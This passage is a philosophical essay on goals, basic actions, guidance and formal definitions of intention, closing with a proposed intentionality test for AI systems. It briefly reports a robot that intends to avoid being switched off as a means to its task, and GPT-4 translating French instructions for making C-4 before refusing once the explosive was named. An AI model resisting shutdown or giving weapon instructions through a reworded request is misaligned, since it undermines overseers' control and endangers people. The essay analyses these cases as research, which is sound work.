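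This argument must be wrong somewhere. Barandiaran and Rama stop the regress with self-maintenance, which an organism does not have to choose. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe goal selection as a decision based on each goal's expected value. A student may decide to become a doctor because of the salary and the comforts it would buy, and their value comes partly from innate needs such as food and warmth. Molinaro and Collins admit that the theory is somewhat circular, since people's present goals also affect what they value. They also report that people pick up many goals from watching others, and it would be implausible to deny that people have these goals just because others had them first.

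The requirement that a system have chosen each of its goals therefore fails. One can also avoid the regress by denying that choosing always serves an earlier goal, since people sometimes just pick something.

### Every third tile

A woman walking down a corridor of 30 tiles, each 25 centimetres wide, decides to step only on every third tile, though nothing depends on whether she does. She steps on tiles 3, 6, 9 and so on, and reaches tile 30 on her tenth step.

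A woman who makes a game of stepping only on every third tile may have some further purpose, such as relieving boredom. That would explain why she plays a game, but not why she chose every third tile, since every fourth would relieve her boredom just as well. Her choice is arbitrary, but it still determines where she steps. If someone left a bag on tile 12, she would move it or stretch over it.

Experiments suggest that such goals are common and work like other goals. Molinaro and Collins describe studies in which children fetched objects efficiently when an experimenter simply asked for them. When the children had to do it playfully, they added unnecessary actions, such as following patterns on the floor. Adults can also immediately value a new, neutral outcome because it fits their current goal, and then learn from it as they would from a reward.

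In Powers's coin game, a player defends an arbitrary goal. She arranges four coins and secretly writes down a condition, such as that three of them lie in a straight line. The experimenter then moves the coins. The player says "no error" if the condition still holds, and otherwise moves the coins to restore it. The experimenter often finds it hard to work out the condition, even though every move is visible. The game requires the player to choose a condition, but she has no reason to prefer a line to a square. She still clearly has a goal when she keeps correcting the line.

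So an arbitrary goal is a real goal. The woman's decision makes it one, and Bedau's proposal that goals must bring some benefit does not help to explain this. Another walker with a stride of 75 centimetres might land on the same ten tiles without thinking about them. Like the person who comes across the 50-euro note, he would not have achieved anything he was aiming at. Treading on tile 14 would be a failure for the woman but not for him.

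She can fail by stumbling, or by losing count and stepping on tile 14 in the belief that it is tile 15. In the second case, she wrongly thinks she is succeeding. Although she made the rule herself, her opinion at each step does not determine whether she has kept to it. The same is true of the player in the coin game, because the player's note records what would count as an error before any coin moves.

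Suppose that at tile 15 the woman gets tired and decides that tile 21 will be far enough. When she stops there, she has achieved her new goal but abandoned the old one. In Barandiaran and Rama's terms, watching her feet more carefully would have been an adjustment, because her goal would have stayed the same. Changing the tile she aims for is abandonment, even if both goals served to pass the time. If she had decided at the start to go on only until she got tired, stopping at tile 21 would have been part of her plan.

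Barandiaran and Rama also expect abandoning a goal to leave a trace, such as frustration, regret or relief. It often does when people care about the goal. Molinaro and Collins cite evidence that runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they set themselves beforehand. A runner who hoped for three and a half hours, settled for four at the halfway point and finished in three hours fifty may therefore be disappointed. But the woman in the corridor might feel nothing when she stops at tile 21, even though she has given up on tile 30.

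A system cannot pursue a goal if it always revises that goal to match what has already happened. If a car is going at 70 miles per hour and its cruise control is set to 65, the device could remove the error either by slowing the car or by resetting the target to 70. A device that always reset its target to the present speed would never detect an error, so it would never adjust the throttle. Similarly, if the woman changed her rule after every step so that wherever her foot had landed was right, she would no longer be trying to step on any particular tile.

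## Must an intentional action have intermediate steps?

The woman in the corridor steps on nine other tiles on her way to tile 30. People often act intentionally in this way, doing one thing to bring about another. It is harder to say whether every intentional action must include such steps, partly because "step" can mean several things.

### The man at the pump

Anscombe discusses a man pumping poisoned water into a cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Suppose that he knows the water is poisoned and wants to kill the people in the house. If someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he can answer that he is pumping water. If they keep asking "why?", he can answer that he is pumping to fill the cistern, and filling it to poison the household. Each answer gives an end. Asking "how?" gives the means, in reverse order: he poisons the household by filling the cistern, which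 he does by pumping, which he does by moving his arm.

Anscombe labels the four descriptions A to D. Each one after A gives an intention with which the man does what the earlier ones describe, so he fills the cistern with the intention of poisoning the household, and he moves his arm with that intention too. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the "why?" questions can often continue into the future. If he hopes to inherit the house, that answers a further "why?", but he is not yet inheriting anything as he pumps.

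Not everything he knowingly brings about belongs in the series. Another man might know about the poison and say that he didn't care and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this kind of answer would not make the poisoning intentional. But she also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so, and we have good reason to question this answer from a man who has killed a family.

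### One action or four?

Anscombe asks when the man poisons the household, and how moving an arm can be an act of poisoning. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, answers that such a man performs only one action, which we can describe in several ways. His example, from a 1971 essay, is a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, the poison kills him without her doing anything more. "She killed him" describes the movement of her hand by one of its effects.

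The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch a description of what someone did to include more and more of its consequences. Davidson adds that only the description stretches. He concludes that "we never do more than move our bodies ..." He later warned that the remark is misleading out of context, since people do build dams and murder one another, by moving their bodies.

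If Davidson is right, the four answers at the pump describe one action, not four steps. But if the victims die a week later, the man seems to have killed them before they died. Davidson discussed a puzzle of this kind and eventually gave up his first solution to it.

Other means are steps that take time of their own. *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge* (Small, 2018) reports an example from the philosopher Michael Thompson, in which a cook breaks an egg to make an omelette. Breaking the egg is only part of making the omelette, so the two cannot be the same action. A means can therefore be either an earlier part of what someone is doing or the same action under another description.

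### Why something must be basic

If someone asks the man at the pump how he moves his arm, he will probably say that he just moves it. Philosophers call an action basic if the agent does it without doing anything else as a means to it. The usual argument that there must be basic actions is that, as Hornsby puts it in *Basic Activity*, "one could never get started if one had always to do something else" first.

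Small's version concerns knowledge. Someone might know that she can make a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding a cocktail onion. This is no use unless she knows how to mix a Martini, and a recipe for a Martini is no use unless she can carry out its instructions. Even an infinite supply of recipes wouldn't help, because each would depend on another, so she must know how to do some things directly.

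Philosophers disagree about which actions are basic. Davidson and Arthur Danto include only movements of the body, such as raising an arm. Hornsby and others include skilled actions, such as tying a shoelace. The same kind of action can be basic on one occasion and not on another. A person usually raises her right arm directly, but she could lift it with her left.

Nobody can point a finger without contracting muscles, and events in the brain come earlier still. Davidson accepts that a person makes these events happen, even one who doesn't know that he has a brain. But he argues that this view still holds, because doing what makes your finger move is the same action as moving your finger, not another action that you must perform first.

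Danto holds that a man who moves his hand and thereby closes a door performs two actions, the first of which causes the second. Davidson replies that the movement of the hand causes the door to close, but does not cause the man's action of closing it. Despite this disagreement, both can accept that the man moves his hand without using any means to do so.

### Pushing a stone

Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), argues that no action is basic in this sense. Suppose a man pushes a stone 8 metres across a yard to a gate. As he sets off, he is pushing it to the halfway point as well as to the gate. Thompson sees no reason to deny that the man is doing this intentionally too, and because he is pushing the stone to the gate. If a curtain hid the second half of the yard, an onlooker could ask why he was pushing the stone to the middle, and the man could sensibly answer that he was pushing it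 to the gate.

The same reasoning applies to the first 2 metres, the first metre and so on. After *n* halvings, the stretch is 8/2ⁿ metres long, which is never zero, so there is no shortest first stretch. Raising an arm also moves something from one place to another, so Thompson thinks it divides in the same way. Small points out that the argument does not need movement. By the same reasoning, a woman who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 has intentionally waited until 12:02.

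If one push contains infinitely many intentional actions, the man can still perform them all, because the shorter ones are parts of the longer ones. At 1 metre per second, he covers the first 4 metres in 4 seconds, the first 2 metres in 2 seconds and the first metre in 1 second, all in one continuous push. He could not start if he had to complete each action before starting the next, because there is no first one. He also does not have to think about each action, since Thompson denies that an action is intentional only under descriptions that pass through the agent's mind.

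The more serious objection is that the man does not push the stone to the halfway point as a means. Kieran Setiya argues that the man doesn't care whether the stone passes through that point and only foresees that it will, as the hired man at the pump foresees the poisoning. Small is uneasy about treating the path as a side effect. A silencer can remove the noise of a gun, which is a side effect of firing it, but nobody can wait until 12:07 without first waiting until 12:02.

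However, something can be unavoidable without being a means. The woman at the bus stop can't wait without growing seven minutes older, but she does not grow older in order to catch the bus. Getting the stone to Thompson's halfway point is a better candidate for a means, because it does bring the stone closer to the gate.

Hornsby replies that stretches of an activity are not always actions. If someone filmed Jones buttering toast, they could stop the film at any moment and so pick out as many stretches as they liked, but Jones did not intentionally do a different thing in each. She also imagines choosing a random point along the path of the stone. The man pushing the stone might have no idea where that point is, and he would have had to find out if someone had told him to push the stone there. He only needs to be able to push the stone and keep track of where it is going.

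This is convincing for points chosen at random. It is less convincing for the halfway point, which anyone who knows the route can work out, and Small notes that Thompson's argument needs only points of that kind. Another of Hornsby's examples counts against Thompson more directly. Clare sets out for a run with no distance in mind, notices after a quarter of a mile that the track has distance markers, and decides to run a mile. She runs a mile intentionally, but she did not run the first quarter because she was running a mile.

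### Are we strangers to our own movements?

Lavin (2012), in *Must There Be Basic Action?*, defends a view close to Thompson's and explains why the dispute matters. According to many philosophers, a person who ties her shoelaces forms an intention, and a trained system in her brain and fingers then carries it out. Lavin compares her to Marx's non-worker, who has ideas for goods and leaves factory workers to make them. On these philosophers' account, she would be delegating her own action and could at best watch it happen.

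Small shares this complaint, but presents it as a demand for a better account, not as proof that there could be none. Lavin's alternative is that people exercising a skill take means that depend on their surroundings, as when someone walks to a place by going round a particular tree. Small finds this incomplete because it does not explain how walking there differs, for the agent, from running or skiing there. Telling someone that she can push a stone to the gate by pushing it halfway and then the rest of the way will not help her if she doesn't know how to push a stone.

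Small proposes that an action can have parts in two ways. A person making a cheese and pickle sandwich butters bread and cuts cheese, and she could do either without making a sandwich. An expert skier makes a short parallel turn by extending her legs and then swinging them without her hips, but she understands these movements only as parts of the turn. A beginner has to put the turn together from separate instructions, which helps explain why his turns are stiff. The expert needs no further reasoning once she intends to turn, yet her turn still has a means-end structure.

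People must know how to do some things directly, or they could never begin to act. As Small points out, this argument does not show that what they do directly has no structure. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a "basic" action is one that needs no further know-how or one that has no means within it. An expert's turn is basic in the first sense, but Small argues that no action is basic in the second.

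### Four kinds of step

"Intermediate steps" can mean any of the following:

- causal stages in the body, such as the firing of nerves and the contraction of muscles
- temporal parts, such as the first half of a push
- means that the agent has in mind, such as pumping in order to fill a cistern
- a plan that the agent made beforehand.

Both sides agree that an action has causal stages, which Davidson accepts even in basic actions. Nerve signals would not support Thompson's view, because nobody sends them as a known means to anything. Both sides also agree that an action has temporal parts, since raising an arm takes time, but Thompson and Lavin require the agent to perform these parts for the sake of the whole.

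Defenders of basic actions hold that some actions are not done by means of any further action, though such an action can have any number of stages and parts. Thompson and Lavin hold that every intentional action is done by means of further actions, but only in a weak sense. The agent must understand each part as belonging to the whole, but need not think about it at the time.

Neither side requires a prior plan. Hornsby notes that a person can start pursuing an end, sure that she will find the next step as she goes. If she decides to walk to the park and already knows the way, she need not work anything out before she starts. Planning matters for intentions about the future, such as the traveller's in March, but someone can act intentionally on the spur of the moment.

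### Raising a hand

Suppose a woman alone in a room raises her hand for no further reason. If asked why, she may say "no particular reason", which Anscombe and Davidson both allow as an answer about an intentional action. If asked how, she can only say that she raised it. Her nerves fired, her muscles contracted, and her hand passed shoulder height on the way up, but she had no plan and used no separate means. She still had the goal of getting her hand in the air, and she might have pulled harder if her sleeve had caught on a chair.

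If someone had caught her wrist when her hand was at shoulder height and asked why it was there, she could have said that she was raising it above her head. Thompson appeals to this sort of explanation. It is a good one, but it explains an unfinished movement by saying what the whole movement would have been. Similarly, a person can explain half of a letter "a" on a page by saying that she was writing an "a", but it would be strange to infer that she had drawn half the letter as a means to drawing all of it.

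Now suppose that she raises her hand at a meeting in order to vote. She can say why she raised it and how she voted. She must also have the means in mind, since a woman who stretches at the wrong moment has not intentionally voted, even if the teller counts her. Yet voting in this way need not take any longer than raising a hand. Kelley, in *How to perform a nonbasic action*, describes the view that raising the arm constitutes the vote as nearly ubiquitous. On that view, the woman's vote has a means and an end but no extra step in time. Kelley argues that a means can sometimes cause a further action rather than constitute it, and extends the point to mental actions such as judging and deciding.

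Her purpose can also affect the movement. A voter has to keep her hand visible until the teller has counted it, while the woman who is alone can drop hers whenever she likes. Small suggests that raising an arm for its own sake is an abstraction from reaching, waving and similar actions, through which people learn to control their bodies. That is a plausible account of how they learn, but a woman who learned to raise her arm by reaching for things can now raise it without reaching for anything.

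An intentional action therefore does not need intermediate steps, in the sense of other actions that the agent takes as means. It may still have parts that she understands only as parts of what she is doing, as Small's skier does. Acting with a *further* intention, such as raising a hand with the intention of voting, does need a means.

### A spider on its web

A spider can walk across its web, or someone can push it across. It moves in both cases, but it does something only in the first. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used spiders in a 1978 paper to argue that agency does not depend on distinctively human abilities. As Butterfill presents the argument, Frankfurt claims that the contrast between what a creature does and what happens to it is the same for spiders and people. If so, we cannot explain the contrast by abilities that spiders lack, such as deliberation.

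Frankfurt's alternative is guidance. An agent guides a movement if the agent would compensate for interference while the movement is going on. An article in Minds Online describes a similar contrast between directing attention and having it captured. A macaque looking for raspberries directs its attention from one place in a bush to another, until a bright object at the edge of its view captures its attention.

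Guidance also helps explain cases in which an intention causes the right movement in the wrong way. For example, a guest intends to spill her drink as a signal to a friend, but the intention makes her so nervous that her hand shakes and spills it. She did not spill the drink intentionally, and a natural explanation is that she was not guiding her hand. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, stops trying to defend causal theories of action against such cases and builds on the idea of control instead.

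However, correcting a disturbance is not enough for guidance by an agent. A person's pupils adjust to changes in the light, but this is not something she does. Small cites Frankfurt's requirement that the agent herself, and not just a system inside her, do the guiding. This gives the right answer about pupils, but it does not explain why a spider guides its legs while a torpedo, which also corrects its course, may be only a mechanism. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds recent versions of the theory problematic and favours Anscombe's approach, on which actions differ inherently from mere movements.

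Butterfill also raises the objection that spiders might have intentions after all, and quotes the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks they very likely lack conceptual intentions. A rule of thumb seems to explain the detours of *Portia*, which look like evidence against Buehler's view.

Whether the spider acts intentionally depends partly on what "intentional" means. The University of Notre Dame's *Questions about intentional action* (2009) observes that spiders qualify if an intentional action is one that the agent guides, but not if it must be deliberate and self-conscious. Still, it is useful to have a word for what the man at the pump has and the spider apparently lacks. He moves his arm with a goal in mind, whereas the spider can steer its legs toward a fly without any thought about why it is moving them. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, similarly distinguishes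 actions done without awareness of reasons from actions done because the agent is aware of reasons for them.

Guidance can therefore give a movement a purpose without intent, in people as well as spiders. A man absorbed in a book may shift in his chair to ease his back, and shift further if a cushion is in the way, though he has not decided to move and would be surprised to hear that he had. Guidance also weakens Lavin's comparison with the factory. A woman who ties her shoelaces while talking does not direct each finger, but she still guides the tying, since she catches a lace if it slips and pulls the knot tight.

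## What does intending add to having a goal?

A man who shifts in his chair to ease his back has a goal but has not decided anything, whereas a traveller who intends to go to Vienna has decided to go before doing anything about it. Some theorists explain the difference by how an intention governs later thinking. Others start from an action and ask which of its effects were the agent's reasons for it.

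### Settling what to do

The philosopher Michael Bratman took the first approach in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). According to his planning theory, people decide some matters in advance and mostly treat them as settled, because they have little time to think when they act and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

Suppose that in February the traveller wanted to spend a certain week of June in Vienna and also wanted to spend it in Lisbon. Deciding on Vienna changes how she thinks in several ways:

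- The question is settled. She does not weigh the two cities again every morning, though she would reconsider if she broke her leg.
- She now has the problem of finding means. She has to work out when to buy the ticket, where to sleep and who will feed the cat. Wanting to see Vienna did not give her any of these tasks.
- Some other options are now closed. If a friend invites her to a wedding in Lisbon that week, she has to decline or change her plan.

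She can keep wanting both cities without making a mistake. But if she forgets about Vienna and promises to attend the wedding, she has two intentions that she cannot carry out together, and that is a mistake. Bratman's requirements are therefore standards that a person can fail to meet and still have intentions.

The theory leaves the timing of action open. In a discussion of AI assistants in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) points out that a standing intention can lie dormant, and that having it does not determine when to act on it. The traveller intends to buy a ticket before June, but that does not determine whether to buy it on a Monday or a Tuesday.

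### Two targets and one hit

Bratman also described an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game she tries to steer a missile into a target. Hitting either target ends both games, and if she is about to hit both at the same time, both games shut down and she hits neither. She knows this, but each target is hard to hit and hitting either one brings a reward, so she tries to hit each one.

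Some invented numbers show why this is sensible. Suppose each hand has a 30 per cent chance of hitting its target, a hit is worth 10, and playing with each hand subtracts 1. Playing both games is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 on average, while playing only one is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.

Suppose she hits target 1, by skill and in just the way she was trying to. She has surely hit it intentionally. Bratman used the case against what he called the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally intended to do it. His argument runs as follows:

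1. If the Simple View is right, the player intended to hit target 1.
2. Her attitude to target 2 was the same, so she intended to hit that as well.
3. She knew that she could not hit both, so it was irrational to intend to hit each of them, just as it would be irrational to plan to spend the same week in Vienna and in Lisbon.
4. But she was not irrational, so the Simple View is false.

On Bratman's view, the player aims at target 1 without intending to hit it. Her aim guides what she does, since she corrects the missile when it drifts. But she has not settled on hitting target 1, and she does not treat that goal as a reason to leave target 2 alone.

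A defender of the Simple View might reply that she intends to hit one target or the other. That is true and consistent with what she knows, but it does not explain why she is steering toward target 1 in particular with her left hand. The reply also gives up the Simple View, because she hit target 1 intentionally and the defender no longer says that she intended to hit it.

One could also reject the third step and say that in a game like this there is nothing wrong with intending both. Anyone who says this must then explain why it is wrong to plan to spend the same week in two cities. The natural explanation is that the traveller will rely on her plan when she books a room, whereas the player doesn't rely on hitting either target. But this explanation keeps Bratman's distinction and uses the word "intend" for both sides of it.

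The player aims at target 1 without being set on hitting it, so a person can aim at an outcome without being set on the action that would achieve it.

### A goal kept until it is achieved or impossible

Computer scientists who wanted to specify how a planning program should behave needed a more exact account of commitment. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), based theirs on the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* if

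GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □ means "from now on, always". In words:

- *x* has the goal that *p* be true later.
- *x* believes that *p* is false now.
- Before *x* drops the goal, *x* will come to believe either that *p* is true or that it never will be.

An intention to act is a special kind of persistent goal, roughly the goal of having done something while believing that one was doing it. A farmer in a drought may have a persistent goal that it rain, but she does not intend rain, because she can't do anything to bring it about.

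Cohen and Levesque's definition uses "goal" narrowly, to mean whatever is true in all the futures an agent has chosen from those it believes possible. Bratman's player believes that no possible future contains both hits, so she cannot have both as goals in this sense, though she can have the goal of hitting one or the other. The definition therefore starts with something closer to a choice than to a want, and adds persistence.

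The third condition is very strict. The traveller who found in April that the trains were full and stayed at home could have flown to Vienna. Getting there was not impossible, so under this condition she did not have a persistent goal in March. But in March she may have been exactly like another traveller who found the same trains full and flew. It is odd for their intentions in March to depend on what they did in April.

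Cohen and Levesque allow an agent to have a goal relative to some other belief or goal, and to drop it when that background changes. If the traveller was going to hear a concert and the orchestra cancels it, she can stay at home without having lacked commitment. This works when the background is a definite reason, like the concert. But if the background can be "I still feel like going", commitment adds almost nothing to wanting.

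Some logics define intention from simpler notions, as Cohen and Levesque do, while others take it as basic (Creel, 2005, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*). *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) takes it as basic, alongside belief and desire, and distinguishes kinds of agent by how long they keep their intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded one gives up when it no longer has the goal. The traveller who stays at home because she has lost interest was open-minded, and we can still say that she intended to go. However, the theory describes how intentions behave without explaining what they are.

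The definition of a persistent goal also has trouble with goals that are already met. Suppose a gardener intends to keep a greenhouse at 20 °C, and at noon it is at that temperature. The second condition requires her to believe that it is not, so she has no persistent goal. Yet she is watching the thermometer, and she shuts a window at four o'clock because she expects a cold evening.

We could say that she gets a new persistent goal each time the temperature slips. That would explain why she lights the heater once the greenhouse is cold, but not why she shuts the window while it is still warm. Alternatively, her goal might be for the greenhouse to have stayed at 20 °C from noon to midnight. This is not yet true at noon, so it satisfies the second condition. But if the temperature drops for five minutes at three o'clock, the goal becomes impossible, and she could give it up and go home, even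 if the orchids would then freeze. It seems better to say that keeping something as it is and bringing something about are different kinds of goal, and that the formula describes only the second.

Foreseen side effects cause a further problem. A patient goes to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt. Cohen and Levesque want to avoid concluding that she intends the pain, and requiring persistence seems to help. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, she stops expecting pain and makes no effort to be hurt, so she was not committed to it. But if nobody offers one, she meets all three conditions: she expects pain in every future she has chosen, believes that she is not yet in pain, and goes on expecting it until it comes. We can tell that she does not intend the pain from what she *would* have done if she had heard of a painless filling, but the definition considers only what she actually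 does.

### If it were going to happen anyway

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) notes that Cohen and Levesque had no easy way to express what would have happened in other circumstances, and no way to represent how much an agent values an outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use both. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of her action if she would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

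*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the idea. In its first formulation, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action, were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome, would be just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not want to water them, so she intends their growth.

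Suppose a woman presses a switch to light a room. Pressing it closes a circuit, which turns on the light, and also makes a click that she dislikes. She values the light at 10, the click at −1 and the effort of pressing at −1, so pressing is worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 and not pressing is worth 0. To find out what she intends, we take one outcome at a time and suppose that it would happen even if she did not press.

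| What would happen anyway | Value of not pressing | Value of pressing | Does she intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| The circuit closes | 10 | 8 | Yes, as a means |
| The switch clicks | −1 | 8 | No |

If the light were going to come on anyway, she would do better to leave the switch alone. The same is true if the circuit were going to close by itself, because that would turn on the light. But if she were going to hear the click anyway, she would still press the switch.

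The definitions also require the set of fixed outcomes to be as small as possible. If we guarantee both the light and the click, not pressing is worth 9, which is more than 8. But guaranteeing the light is enough on its own, so the click is left out of the set. Without this requirement, we could make any side effect look intended by pairing it with the light.

The woman can intend to turn on the light without having a circuit in mind, and even if there is no circuit. If the press turns on the light directly, the figures for the light stay the same. Ward and colleagues draw a decision, its outcomes and the agent's utility (a measure of how good things are for the agent) as points, with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the outcome and from there to the utility. Each part of that path can be a single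 arrow, so on these definitions, intending an outcome doesn't require any steps between the action and the outcome.

Suppose a woman wants her hand in the air enough to make the effort of raising it. If someone else were going to lift it, she could save that effort, so she intends her hand to be up. But suppose instead that she values the stretch, which she gets only by raising the hand herself. Having it lifted would then be no substitute, and there may be no separate outcome that she intends.

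Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a second definition for such cases, about intending the action itself. An agent intended an action if she had an alternative and expected the action to be at least as good for her as any alternative. This gives the right answer about the stretch, but a worse one about a man who eats a fourth biscuit while believing that he would be better off without it. By the definition he did not intend to eat it, even though he took it from the tin and chewed it. The problem is that people often don't do what they expect to be best for them.

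### Means and side effects

The test explains why people consider some results of an action intended and others not. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By this test, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

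This is what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the result, at least as a means. A wider notion, indirect intent, also includes almost certain side effects of what the agent directly intends. Ward and colleagues take an example from the researcher Hal Ashton, in which a person puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths play no part in the plan, but a court would be unlikely to call them unintended. The counterfactual definitions identify what a person was acting for. They do not try to capture indirect intent, and they leave open what else the person should be held responsible for.

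An agent who intends an end also intends the necessary means to it. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it has finished. If any of these were going to happen anyway, the robot could leave out that part of its plan, so it intends all of them, including staying switched on.

People often have more than one reason for what they do, and then the rough version of the test fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Suppose each death is worth 50 to him and he is sure of escaping arrest. If Rufus were going to die anyway, planting the bomb would still be worth 100 and doing nothing only 50, so Louis would plant it. The same is true for Sibella, so the rough test implies that he intends neither death. The full definition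 lets us treat several outcomes as guaranteed together. If both deaths were guaranteed, doing nothing would also be worth 100, and Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb. Guaranteeing only one death would still leave him a reason, so he intends both.

The choice of alternative also makes a difference. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars, which is worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3. The effort of working subtracts 1, so the job is worth 7 in total. He could have taken another job with the same pay and effort that would have pleased his parents instead. Pleasing them is worth 2, so that job is worth 6. Staying at home is worth 0.

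Compared with staying at home, the man intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because staying at home becomes as good only if he gets both anyway (5 + 3 = 8). Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because the other job would be worth 6 + 3 = 9 if she were going to be impressed anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result because he takes the money for granted in the second comparison. The result also fits how people answer "Why do you work?" and "Why did you take that job?" differently. But it would be strange if his intentions changed with the question. It is more natural to say that he had both aims all along and only one explains why he chose this job over the other.

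A harder problem is how finely to divide up what happens. In a well-known philosophical example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track where there is one man. If she pulls it, she doesn't intend the man's death, since she would pull it even if he were going to survive. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops short of the five only because it hits the man. Here Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's answer depends on which variables their model uses. If it has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, she intends the hit but not the death. If one variable stands for both, she intends the death.

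The same thing can happen with the switch. If we describe the click and the closing of the circuit as one event, "the switch clicks shut", then the woman intends that event. The choice of description is harmless here, but someone who has driven a trolley into a man could excuse himself by describing the hit and the death as separate events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the person cannot imagine the hit without the death. The answer then depends on how the agent sees the situation, which seems right for intention, but it also means that we cannot get the answer from the mathematics alone.

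Separating means from ends can matter even when nobody is harmed. Suppose a student gets a utility of 10 from good grades, another 10 from the job they will bring, and −1 from studying. If she were going to get the job anyway, she would still study, since studying would give her 19 and not studying 10. If she were going to get the grades anyway, the job would follow, and she would get 20 without studying. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to stop her studying, so by the definition she intends the grades but not the job. This is plainly wrong, since she wants the job as much as the grades. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her. She would then stop studying if both this feeling and the job were guaranteed, but not if only one were, so both count as intended. This works, but whoever builds the model has to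 know already what she intends to see that the extra variable is needed.

### What the test detects

Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. The difference is large in the case of Bratman's player. Suppose target 1 would be hit anyway whenever her left hand would have hit it. She could then rest that hand and play only with the right, which would be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 5, more than the 4 she gets from playing with both. So by this test she intends to hit target 1 when she does hit it, and the same holds for target 2. Bratman denies that she intends either. The test detects what she is aiming at but does not require her aims to fit together into a plan.

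Ward and colleagues claim to capture commitment because their full definition concerns an agent's choice of a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation it may face. The traveller's policy in March could include buying a ticket in May. But an agent in their model chooses its policy once, so the model doesn't cover whether she should stick to it when she is tempted to reconsider in April. Bratman used the notion of a settled question to address this problem.

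The test separates a thermostat from a person. Suppose that on a cold morning the sun is certain to warm the room within ten minutes. A person who knew this and only wanted the room to be warm by then would leave the heating off. The thermostat would light the boiler anyway, because it responds only to the current temperature of its strip. Even if it has a goal in the broad sense, guaranteeing the outcome in advance makes no difference to what it does.

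This suggests a way to look for intentions without knowing what an agent believes or wants, which Ward and colleagues turned into a second, behavioural definition. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when an observer guarantees that outcome. They applied this definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a program has to reach a coin past enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the trained program, it still carried on to the end. By this definition, it had not intended to get the coin, although it had collected many during training. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

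A change in behaviour can be misleading, however. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this would suggest that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have connected the French text with explosives until the prompt named them, or that the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test requires changing one outcome and nothing else, which is hard to do by adding a sentence to a prompt.

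The two formal accounts also disagree about luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and benefits whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the program but not one it can cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition treats the best outcome that the agent considers possible as intended, so it implies that the program intends the user to fall asleep with the app running. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes this, because an outcome that would have occurred whatever the agent did cannot have been its reason for acting. They are right, since a person can be delighted by a stroke of luck without having intended it.

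### Grading intent

Lawyers usually have to infer intent from conduct, and *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI systems, called the Functional Intentionality Test. The test draws on American case law and on philosophers including Anscombe and Bratman. It defines intentionality as a pattern of behaviour, not as consciousness, and is meant to identify when a system acts enough like an intentional agent to need closer supervision. Evaluators score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

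| Dimension | What earns 0 | What earns 4 | Does it demand more than a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacting | Keeping to robust goals in many contexts | Not at the lower scores |
| Foresight | Anticipating nothing | Reliably forecasting several possible futures | Yes |
| Volition | Acting only when prompted | Sustained, self-directed activity | Yes |
| Temporal commitment | Dropping tasks at once | Keeping to plans under severe disturbance | Partly |
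| Coherence | Contradictory reasoning | Consistent reasoning in all contexts | Yes |

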